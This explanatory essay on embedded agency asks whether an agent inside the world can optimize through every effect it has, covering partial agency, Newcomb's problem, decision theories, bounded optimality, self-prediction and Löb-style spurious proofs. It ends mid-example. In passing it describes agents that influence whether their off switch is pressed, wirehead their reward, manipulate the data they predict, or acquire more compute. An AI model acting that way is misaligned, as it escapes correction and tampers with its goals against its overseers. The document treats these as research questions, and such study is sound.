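# Can an agent inside the world optimize through every effect it has?

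## The claim, and what a full agent would be

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any computer that runs decision software. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a Cartesian agent, an idealized agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving observations. The name recalls Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In a Cambridge talk titled *Embedded Agency*, Garriga Alonso (2019) said that this idealization omits the brain or computer that runs the decision-making algorithm, and that whatever modifies the brain or computer can change the algorithm.

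Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in a survey also called *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and changes it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and playing well means finding the inputs with the best outputs. The player's brain is outside the game, and the player need not think about it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the same structure. It considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same material, and has no clear boundary where its outputs begin.

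That missing line matters to anything that tries to get the best result. A chess computer choosing a move also draws current, runs down its clock and leaves traces in memory that an opponent might read. If one of these side effects affects whether the computer wins, it is a channel, which means a route by which an agent's computation affects something the agent values. Chosen actions are one channel among several. Some writers suspect that no agent inside the world can optimize through all its channels.

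### Partial and full agency

Abram Demski's post *Partial Agency* (2019) defines a full agent as one that optimizes through every channel it has. A partial agent optimizes through some channels and treats what flows through the others as fixed, and each channel it leaves out is a partiality. The post draws examples from several fields. In a Nash equilibrium in game theory, each player chooses the best strategy against the others' strategies, ignoring that the others know this player's strategy and respond to it. A system that learns to predict adjusts its forecasts to fit events but does not adjust events to fit its forecasts, though that would also reduce its error. An agent with a steep time preference gives up large later gains for small early ones, and a more patient agent can take its money by repeatedly offering such trades. An agent that updates on an observation no longer cares how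 well its policy would have served it if it had observed something else. A machine that respects its off switch does not use its influence over whether anyone presses the switch.

Some of these look like defects, and others look like things a designer would want. In Demski's view, researchers who want agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma are removing barriers to full agency, while those who want a machine to accept shutdown are adding them. He had long belonged to the first group because he assumed that capable agents would drift towards full agency anyway, since a partial agent misses gains that another agent could collect. But partial agency is everywhere, which puzzled him. He tentatively suggested that learning processes reward it by default.

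He labelled the post as very rough intuitions and called partial agency "probably confused". He found it odd to call a short-sighted agent partial, since it may simply prefer the present. Defining a channel by what the agent values removes this difficulty. If an agent does not care about next year at all, its effects on next year are not channels, and ignoring them does not make it partial. He also doubted that an agent lacks anything when it refuses to wirehead, which means tampering with its own goals or reward signal to register success. This doubt is harder to answer, because wireheading can change what the agent values, and someone then has to decide whether the old values or the new ones count.

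Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also objected in the comments on *Partial Agency* that nobody wants to minimize the gap between beliefs and reality for its own sake. He argued that accurate beliefs are a means to other ends, and that an agent drops a means when it stops serving the end. In his view, the distinction between means and ends therefore explains the prediction example better than the distinction between partial and full agency. Demski agreed that accuracy is a means but thought this left something unexplained. Engineers who train a predictor do make accuracy the final aim, and training still changes the beliefs rather than the events.

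### Two firms

The Nash case has a compact formula. Write the agent's payoff as U(x′, x), where x′ is the strategy that the agent plays and x stands for what the others do because they know the agent's strategy. In equilibrium,

x = argmax over x′ of U(x′, x),

where "argmax" means the value of x′ that makes U largest. The agent varies the first argument and holds the second still, although both are the same strategy. One round of maximizing therefore does not solve the equation. The solution has to be a fixed point, a value that reproduces itself: once the others have reacted to x, x must still be the best thing to play. A full agent would maximize U(x′, x′) and let both arguments move together. Demski compares the restricted version to a stop-gradient, the term in machine learning for an optimization step that ignores one of the ways in which a variable affects the result.

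Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. The first produces x, the second produces y, and the market price is 12 − x − y. The first firm earns x(12 − x − y). If it treats y as fixed, its best output is (12 − y)/2. Likewise, if the second firm treats x as fixed, its best output is (12 − x)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose that the second firm knows x when it chooses, either because it watches the first firm's factory or because it understands how the first firm decides. It will produce y = (12 − x)/2. Substituting this into the first firm's profit gives x(12 − x)/2, which is largest at x = 6. The second firm then produces 3, the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18. Economists call the first outcome the Cournot equilibrium and the second the Stackelberg outcome. The first firm's extra profit of 2 comes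 entirely from its effect on the second firm's output, which the first calculation left out. At an output of 4, a slight increase gains the first firm nothing if its rival's output stays fixed. But the rival cuts half a unit for each unit the first firm adds, which keeps the price from falling as far.

The first firm loses the better outcome if it reasons in the narrower way. With the rival producing 3, it could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. But if it habitually reasons like that, the rival will know and will produce 3.75, which leaves the first firm with about 16.9. Further revisions of the same kind bring its output back to 4 and its profit to 16. To keep the profit of 18, the firm has to pass up a change that looks like only a gain when it makes the choice.

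The first firm's profit of 18 also depends on its rival being a partial agent, which takes the first firm's output as given and does the best it can. If both firms produce 6, each expecting the other to produce less, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. An instruction to optimize through the other party's reaction is complete only when something else determines that reaction, and the definition of a full agent doesn't determine it when both parties are full agents.

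### Newcomb's problem and three rules of choice

The rival firm reacts to an output it can observe or infer, but in a harder case the reaction is already in the past. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) presents a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

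| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either column, and nothing the agent does now can change which column it is in. But with a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, people who take one box collect $990,000 on average, while those who take both collect $11,000.

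Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The act does not cause the prediction, so an agent following CDT takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that CDT's defenders respond to the record of winnings by saying that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some add that a person who expects to meet the predictor would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, though actually taking one box would still be irrational. They thereby concede that the agent's way of deciding affects the prediction, and through it the money the agent values. CDT leaves out this channel at the moment of choice. The LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory* traces the omission to the Cartesian picture, since an agent following CDT treats its own decision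 as though nothing in the world had caused it.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that it is about to take only one box would be excellent news about that box's contents, so it takes only one. Demski therefore places EDT nearer to full agency than CDT. But an act can be good news about an outcome without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes medical cases in which an illness and a pleasant habit have the same underlying cause. Giving up the habit would be good news about the illness but would do nothing to prevent it, yet on the usual analysis an agent following EDT would give it up. So an agent can waste effort on a channel of influence that does not exist, as well as fall short of full agency by ignoring one that does.

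Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looks best from a prior fixed before any observation. The theory goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where Wei Dai asked what follows if a decision algorithm returns one output rather than another. Every process that runs the algorithm or a logically equivalent one, including a predictor's accurate simulation, returns the same output. The agent should therefore choose as if it were setting all these outputs at once, which means taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

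Dai's main example also separates UDT from EDT. An agent holds $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the predictor is never wrong, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it will refuse under both CDT and EDT, because it knows the coin did not land tails and it cannot win the $10,000. An agent following UDT pays, because it still counts the effect of its policy on the tails payout. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this rule makes sense only if the earlier self, whose prior is used to evaluate policies, could foresee every situation, while an embedded agent has to be able to think of possibilities that are new to it.

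### The view from outside the universe

Each of these rules takes in some effects and may miss others. Shah's comment on *Partial Agency* offers a standard that includes every effect. It describes a hypothetical algorithm outside the universe that simulates all of history and lets the agent act along the way. At the end, the algorithm scores how good that history was, uses the score to improve the agent, and runs history again, repeating this until no further improvement is possible. It doesn't discount later rewards, since the score can include any preference for earlier ones.

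An agent produced in this way has every aspect of full agency, because all its effects end up in the final score, whatever route they take. If something inside the universe predicts the agent, the algorithm will find the behaviour that does best given the predictions. If the agent plays games against others who hold beliefs about it, it will depart from the Nash equilibrium when it can gain by shaping those beliefs. In the two-firm market, it would produce 6. Demski broadly agreed, describing full agency as a fully Cartesian, idealized form of UDT in which learning amounts to a search for the best policy.

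The construction requires the learning process to be outside the world. Shah gave two reasons why nothing inside could copy it: a learner in the world sees only fragments of histories, and it usually treats each fragment as an independent sample. A system trained on questions and answers therefore cannot learn that its first answer changed the second question. A system trained on separate episodes cannot learn that its conduct in one changed the next, and a player trained on transcripts of single games cannot learn that its opponents are adapting to it. Demski accepted these as clear cases but came to think the independence assumption was a red herring, because some predictors that don't make it also receive no systematic reward for manipulating their data.

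Shah's other reason is more general. Because the learning process is part of the world, the world can contain something that predicts what the process will produce and makes that product do badly. This construction, called diagonalization, shows that no embedded learning process does best in every possible world. It leaves open whether some process does best in a particular world, because an environment built to make one learner fail may be harmless to another, and the actual world may contain no such trap.

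### Three readings of the claim

"No embedded agent can be a full agent" can mean at least three things, depending on what it takes to optimize through a channel.

It may mean that no program running inside the world gets the best score once all its effects count. In this form the claim is hard to sustain. If only finitely many programs fit on a given machine, at least one of them has the top score, and no other embedded program beats it. Demski and Garrabrant cite a similar definition of intelligence by Orseau and Ring (2012), in which a designer considers reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. The best program need not be clever. In the market example, a factory wired to make 6 units whatever happens would earn 18 without any model of its rival.

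The claim may instead be about reasoning, that no embedded agent can represent all its own effects and weigh them against each other. On this reading, the factory with the fixed output isn't a full agent, because it doesn't weigh any effects. A firm that arrives at 6 by calculation has to model its rival, including the rival's model of the firm, and so has to model itself. An agent that modeled the world in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and its model of itself would have to be as big as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." The claim about reasoning can be true even if the claim about scores is false, since a program can have the best effects without containing a description of them.

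On the last reading, no learning process leads to full agency, whether or not full agents are possible. Suppose that both firms start at 6 and each adjusts its output every quarter to whatever would have been best against the other's last output. They go to 3, then 4.5, then 3.75, and converge on 4. Neither discovers that steadily producing 6 would have pushed the other down to 3. Demski gives a general reason to expect such results. Learning needs repetition and feedback, so it tends to cut experience into episodes, and an action gets no credit for its effects beyond its own episode.

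He nevertheless wrote that it was "absolutely not a conjecture on my part" that all learning algorithms produce partial agents, though he soon proposed a version of that conjecture, along with a reason to doubt it. In the original post he suggested two possible ways around the obstacle: studying what happens as an agent discounts the future less and less, and studying how agents behave in the long run if they can bind themselves in advance. He also thought that full agency might be attainable in pieces, so that an agent could, for instance, learn to cooperate with others who reason as it does while still not optimizing through other channels.

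## The best program as judged from outside, and the cost of thinking

Testing whether an embedded program gets the best score once all its effects count requires a definition of the score. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) supplied one. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau stressed that the world would compute an intelligent program as well as contain it.

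Orseau and Ring remove the Cartesian boundary in two steps. They first put the program's code and memory inside the environment, which can read and rewrite both, while a separate machine of unlimited power still runs the program. They then let the environment run it too. The program no longer needs a stated time limit, because the world determines how much it can compute. Among programs of at most l bits, the best one is

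π* = argmax over π₁ in Π(l) of V(π₁),

where V satisfies

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)].

Here π₁ is the program, both code and memory, when someone puts it into the world, and Π(l) is the set of programs that fit within l bits. πₜ is whatever occupies the program's place at step t, which may be the original program, a version rewritten by itself or by somebody else, or the wreckage of the program. ρ represents the world and gives the probability of each possible πₜ given everything that came before. The utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t, where all the weights add up to 1. V is the expected total of the weighted utilities. It averages over what might come next, and for each possibility adds the weighted utility of that step to the value of everything after it. The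 limit l applies only to the starting program, which may grow once it is running.

The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations. A program affects the world by running in it, and everything that follows enters the score through ρ. If running π₁ tends to corrupt its code or memory, ρ gives a high probability to a damaged π₂ and the score falls. ρ can also depend on every bit of π₁, so if someone reads the program and reacts, the reaction counts too, provided it can affect the value of u. Orseau and Ring allow for this by letting πₜ cover the whole environment at later steps, while π₁ is limited to l bits.

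Newcomb's problem is simple under this definition. Someone outside the world inserts a program, the predictor then examines it, and a program that takes one box scores higher than a program that takes both. Even a defender of CDT can accept this ranking, because inserting the program causes the prediction.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The program is the starting pattern of a small square of cells, and it scores 1 for every step that a certain part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern may have to detect and avoid them. That pattern need not contain any representation of the utility function used to score it.

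### The best program for a given machine

Seventeen years earlier, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard of rationality that a real program could meet. No real program can be perfectly rational, taking the best act at every instant, because working out the best act takes time. AI researchers had often settled for programs that eventually return the choice that would have been right when they started calculating. Such a chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. AIXI is an extreme case of the same problem. It ranks first on a measure of intelligence that ignores how much computation an agent uses, and Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent built to that measure would compute forever and never act.

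Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if it is

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the finite set of programs that M can run, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility of the histories that result when M runs l in them. Their example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. Its memory holds 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions, including the clock.

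The definition counts the time that thinking takes. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures for answering a question. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. Run alone, the 7-second procedure finishes before the deadline 30% of the time, so it averages 0.21. The 5-second procedure gives worse answers but finishes in time half the time, so it averages 0.25. Running all three in order also averages 0.25, because an earlier answer can be used if the deadline arrives before a later one is ready.

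Other effects of thinking don't appear in this score. A program affects V only through what the machine outputs at each moment, so two programs that produce the same outputs at the same times get the same score, even if one draws ten times as much current or leaves traces that an opponent can read. Under Orseau and Ring's definition, such programs can get different scores. The definition also covers improvements that a program makes to the device it runs on.

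### Why a best program exists, and who could find it

There are 2^(l+1) − 1 strings of at most l bits, counting the empty one, and each has a single score once ρ, u and the weights are fixed. At least one is therefore a best embedded program, meaning one that scores highest when someone outside the world counts all its effects. This holds even in a world full of hostile predictors, because the scores already include the effects of how they respond to each program. The claim against full agency is therefore false if it means that every embedded program does worse than some other embedded program.

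The argument depends on the set of programs being finite. If programs could be of any length, and the best program of each length n scored 1 − 1/n, there would be no best program, because some longer program would always score higher. Orseau and Ring added the length limit because the optimal program might otherwise be infinitely long.

The definition of the best program also needs a fixed prior over worlds. Orseau and Ring note that diagonalization can produce a trap for any agent, meaning an environment that rewards every agent except that one, so which program is best depends on how likely such traps are. Suppose program P scores 0.9 in ordinary worlds and program Q scores 0.8. With probability ε, the world is instead a trap for P, where P scores 0 and Q scores 1. P's expected score is 0.9(1 − ε), and Q's is 0.8(1 − ε) + ε, so P is ahead only if ε is below 1/11. Choosing the better program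 therefore requires a probability for the trap, which the definition doesn't provide.

If ρ were the actual world in full detail, the best program might rank first by luck. For example, if u measures money, a program that happens to contain next week's winning lottery numbers may beat every program that reasons well. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior for ρ, which gives some weight to every computable world, and adjusting it by whatever people know about the real one. They admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ".

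Finding the program is harder still. Trying every candidate is infeasible even for the 8-megabyte chess machine. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that, for bounded optimality, it isn't obvious which distribution of problems to assume, and that even with a distribution, designing a provably optimal agent is typically intractable. Orseau and Ring note that a related definition with a universal prior gives an equation that no computation can evaluate, although the program that solves it is computable.

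Like the algorithm that Shah imagined outside the universe, the definition ranks programs from a position that no programmer occupies. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that set the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, and then observe that the programmers are part of the environment too. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider a program that uses the same standard to choose its own next version. Such a program must reason about its own future behaviour, which exposes it to the paradoxes of self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid these paradoxes by computing each program's value from outside. The best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which gives the higher value in its world.

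### Three programs

Having the best program is different from knowing which program is best, as this example shows. A question has two possible answers. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns none, and each step of computing subtracts 1 point. Program A guesses. Program B computes for two steps and is right 90% of the time. Program C uses one step to work out that B is the best way to answer, and then runs B.

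| Program | Steps | Chance of being right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| B | 2 | 90% | 7 |
| C | 3 | 90% | 6 |

B ranks first. This agrees with a theorem of Russell and Subramanian for tasks where each unit of running time lowers the score by the same amount. In such tasks, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. C gives the same answers as B and can also establish that B's method is the right one, but establishing this earns nothing here and lowers C's score by 1.

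Thinking about how to think can help when some questions are easier than others. Suppose that 40% of questions are easy, so that a guess is always right, while B still takes two steps and errs one time in ten. Let C use one step to find out whether a question is easy, then guess if it is and run B if it isn't. A now averages 7, the same as B, and C averages 7.2. C is the best of the three, but it does no computation to establish that. A fourth program that used a step to do so before running C would average 6.2.

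The extra step of investigating matters less if the agent can reuse the result many times. In the original example, a version of C that faces a thousand similar questions could take its extra step once and then run B throughout, earning 6,999 where B earns 7,000 and A earns 5,000. An agent that starts out guessing would gain a great deal by investigating in this way. The benefit depends on the later questions being similar and on the agent recognizing that they are.

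An embedded agent can also influence the cost of thinking, for example by buying a faster machine or moving its work to a time when electricity is cheap. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists evaluating increases in an agent's own computing resources among the problems that arise once a system is embedded in the real world. If a faster machine cut the cost of a step to 0.5, B would earn 8 and C 7.5. At zero cost they would tie at 9. C never overtakes B, because both give the same answers and C always takes longer.

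The time and energy that thinking uses therefore form a channel, and a program can do as well as possible through it without ever evaluating it, as B does. An agent that tries to calculate how much to think has a harder task, because the calculation uses the same resources as the thinking it is meant to control.

### Deciding how to decide

The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. A person who has to bet on the digit should therefore compute it, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to a paradox.

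Russell and Subramanian quote the statistician I. J. Good's 1971 definition of "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." They object that no agent can meet this standard, at least if it applies to one decision at a time. In chess, a type II rational player would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before time runs out. But selecting those positions may take more computation than choosing a move directly. Good's own procedure for chess was nearly practical, but far from optimal by his definition. Russell and Subramanian grant that he may have had the design of the whole agent in mind, in which case his standard is closer to theirs.

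An agent can also try to save time and energy on the selection by first choosing a method of selecting. But choosing a method uses time and energy too, as does any method for making that choice. Wherever the agent stops, it hasn't weighed what its last round of deliberation used, because weighing that would have added another round. An agent that applies Good's rule from the inside therefore optimizes only some of the time and energy its thinking uses and treats the rest as fixed.

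The agent's optimization may be only slightly incomplete. Russell and Subramanian describe ways to control deliberation with little computation, such as programs whose answers improve the longer they run, and precomputed estimates of how much a further computation is likely to change the decision. They see no reason to suppose that these approximations are optimal, but an agent that uses them can lose little on each decision.

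Mongin (2000), in *Does optimization imply rationality*, sees the regress as a significant argument that optimizing does not imply being rational. Lin (2014) notes that people do stop moving to higher levels in daily life, and asks what would make stopping rational. Someone who scores programs from outside does not need to answer that question, because B stops where it should and scores 7 whether or not anything in B could justify stopping there.

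### Lipman's fixed point

Economists ran into the regress when they tried to model people who don't always find the best action. A common approach assumes that finding it takes time and effort, and that people choose the best procedure for deciding after taking these into account. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why someone who can't choose actions perfectly should be able to choose procedures perfectly. Adding a choice among procedures for choosing procedures only moves the problem up a level. He still proves that the approach can be consistent.

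In Lipman's example, a person may take either $100 or a payment that is $200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and zero if it is. The person has all the information needed to work out whether it is prime but doesn't know the answer, so Lipman treats the answer as uncertain. Besides picking a payment, the person can try to test the number on a calculator, though they may not know whether the calculator can handle it. They can also buy a book of algorithms to help them choose a test, though they may be unsure about the book too.

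Lipman builds this up in levels. He starts with the available actions and the person's uncertainty about them. He adds every procedure that could reduce this uncertainty, where a procedure is a plan that performs a computation, looks at the result, and then either acts or computes again. The new procedures bring new uncertainty, for instance about their costs, which calls for further procedures. Write U(O) for the person's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U) for all the actions and procedures available when the uncertainty is U. The question is whether there is a fixed point, a set of options with

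O = D(U(O)).

At a fixed point, every way of reducing the uncertainty is already one of the options, and the model already contains the uncertainty about every option. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not generally reach a fixed point, because a procedure could compute something about level 1, then something about level 2, and so on without end, and would belong to none of those levels. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels using the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. A single procedure can generate only a limited number of different histories of computation, because each computation has a limited range of possible outputs. Some level is therefore so high that no procedure can draw on levels leading all the way up to it. Every procedure possible at that level has already appeared at a lower one, so the construction adds nothing new.

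Lipman's proof assumes that every history of computation has finite length, although a procedure may keep computing forever. He also assumes that each computation uses information from a limited number of levels, though the limit may be a very large infinite number. Without a limit, a computation could answer any yes-or-no question about the person's uncertainty. There are always more such questions than states of uncertainty, so no description of the uncertainty could cover all the procedures. Finally, adding options must not change how the person views the existing ones. Lipman considers this reasonable because the economist building the model adds the options, and the person deciding does not go through the sequence. He assumes almost nothing about whether the person's views are accurate. For something like a real computer, the ordinary sequence of levels is enough, without the infinite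 ordinals, if computations have finitely many possible outputs, every procedure has a limit on its number of steps, and each computation draws on fewer than some fixed finite number of levels.

Lipman proves that there is a description of the agent's options and perceptions under which it is consistent to say that the agent has limited rationality and that it chooses the best of its options as it perceives them. The proof doesn't show how to construct this description.

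This isn't enough for full agency, because the option the agent perceives as best may be a poor one. Suppose an agent facing the question in the earlier example has the impression that guesses are right nine times in ten and that no computation is worth doing. It guesses, which is optimal given its perceptions, but it earns 5 where B earns 7. Lipman says that an agent's perception of what is best may be far from correct. In his model, the regress ends in a first impression, which the agent acts on without further evaluation. How good that impression is depends on how the agent acquired it, through design or experience, and the fixed point places almost no restriction on that.

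Lipman also remarks that even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. A program like C can determine how well B does, but not how well C itself does. A further program could evaluate C but would have the same limitation.

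## Why an agent cannot fully predict itself

Some effects of an agent's computation depend on its output, as when a rival or a predictor reacts to the agent's choice. An agent that weighs all its effects must therefore model a world that includes a choice it is still working out. If no embedded agent can do this, then none can represent and weigh all its own effects.

### An environment that pays for the other act

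Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent running a deterministic program can eventually learn to act well in every computable world. This holds even if acting well means only that the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero. Their proof uses the agent's own program to construct an environment in which the agent fails.

The agent has two actions, up and down, and its deterministic program picks one based on the history so far. At each step, the environment runs a copy of the program on the same history and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the copy's, and 0 if they match. The copy always picks what the agent picks, so the agent gets 0 at every step, while a program that did the opposite would get 1. The environment is computable because the agent's program is, so it belongs to the class of environments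 in which the agent has to do well. The same construction works against any other deterministic program.

Knowing about the trap doesn't help the agent. If it predicts that it will go up, it sees that down would yield 1 and goes down instead. If it predicts down, it goes up, so either prediction becomes false when the agent acts on it.

An agent that chooses by tossing a coin does better. If the environment's copy of the agent can only toss a separate coin, the two differ half the time and the agent averages 0.5. If the environment has access to the agent's probabilities, it can reward only the less likely act, so an agent that goes up 70% of the time would average 0.3. The agent does best against such an environment by choosing both acts with equal probability, which still gets it only half of the available reward. Lattimore and Hutter note that their proof does not rule out that a program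 with access to random numbers could meet their standard.

So no program does best in every world. Even the coin-flipper scores only 0.5 in a world that always rewards going up. A given prior may still have a best embedded program, which need not be the coin-flipper. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance of a trap for programs that always go up and a 30% chance of a trap for programs that always go down. Then always going down scores 0.7 on average, while tossing a coin scores 0.5.

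Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a similar trap against the standard theory of rational choice. Their agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the 0.5, and pays 0 otherwise. The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical truth, including what its own program returns. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the gamble is worth 1, so it gambles. If it knows that it will gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it takes the 0.5. Both cases are contradictory, so no deterministic agent can satisfy the theory on this problem.

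Oesterheld and his co-authors drop the assumption of logical omniscience and consider how an agent should learn over a long series of decisions. Before each choice, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis's predictions keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, the agent has to keep testing it, and can reject it indefinitely only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions.

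The hypothesis "take the certain option and earn 0.5" is always correct about the reward, so the agent has to raise its own estimate to at least 0.5. Because the gamble yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent can earn what it estimates only by taking the certain option almost every time. It doesn't need to know what the gamble would have yielded on the occasions when it took the certain option.

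This solution avoids the contradiction, but the theory only describes what happens in the long run, and its agents are partial agents. They choose whatever gives the most reward in the present decision, regardless of how the choice affects later ones.

### Taking five dollars over ten

An agent's knowledge of itself can also mislead it in a world without traps. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows which bill it will take, it has trouble working out what would happen if it took the other. A common method is to calculate the expected payoff given each act. To find the probability of a result given that it takes the $10, the agent divides the probability that both happen by the probability that it takes the $10. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide zero by zero.

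An agent that reasons by proof gets a definite answer, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and the program that determines the payoffs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the 5 never pays more than the 10.

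The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
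2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning, and so it can prove this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

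Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent does get 5, and the part of P about the 10 is true only because the agent never takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent doesn't correct its choice by thinking longer, because the proof is sound and that choice keeps the conclusion true.

They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the 5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and takes the 10 only by default. A different agent could search for proofs about the two payoffs, shortest first, accept the first one it finds, and take the better bill. It would get the 10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it doesn't get much longer when the payoffs are harder to calculate. If the world produced the same payoffs through a long, complicated computation, this agent would find the spurious proof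 first.

Making an agent uncertain of its act because its hardware might fail, a popular suggestion, avoids dividing by zero but doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, since it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left and learns nothing about the path on the right. Proofs like the one above can also still work when the agent is uncertain about its situation. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

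Another repair, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally try each act at random, so that it learns from experience what the $10 bill is worth. The direct cost can be small. An agent that takes the $5 bill once in a hundred rounds averages $9.95 instead of $10. However, the repair works by limiting what the agent knows about itself. If the agent could predict when it will explore, it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of which act it will take does something else.

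An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration when others predict its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant describe a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A rare random theft might benefit the candidate, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off. But the interviewer would reject a candidate with a policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft only from its random experiments would therefore overestimate the value of a policy of stealing.

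Anyone looking at the problem from outside sees the right answer at once. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a person has already divided the world into an agent and a function from its actions to payoffs. An agent inside the world doesn't observe this function, yet people still take the $10. Someone who is sure of doing so may think that they would take the $5 only if they were blind, but this strange prediction does no harm because it still makes the $5 look worse. Demski and Garrabrant don't know what people do that their formal agents don't.

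### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own acts. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi similarly held that agents cannot predict an act while deliberating about whether to do it. One argument for their view is that a bet on one's own act changes the probability it is supposed to reveal. The odds at which people would bet on rain show how likely they think it is, but someone who stands to win $100 by walking to work has a new reason to walk. Levi also argued that agents who are certain they will choose rationally would have to rule out every inferior act in advance, leaving them nothing to decide.

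James Joyce and Alan Hájek defended assigning probabilities to one's own acts. Hájek replied that the argument about bets exposes a weakness in betting as a measure of belief, not a lack of belief. An onlooker can reasonably think it 80% likely that a colleague will walk to work, and the colleague usually has at least as much evidence. Joyce granted that beliefs about one's own acts are unusual, because deciding to act can make them true, but he saw no reason agents should not have them.

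These probabilities can affect what an agent ought to do. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, discusses a case devised by Andy Egan. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them dead unless you are one, and you believe that only a psychopath would press the button. In Schwarz's version, pressing is worth −90 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you aren't, and doing nothing is worth 0.

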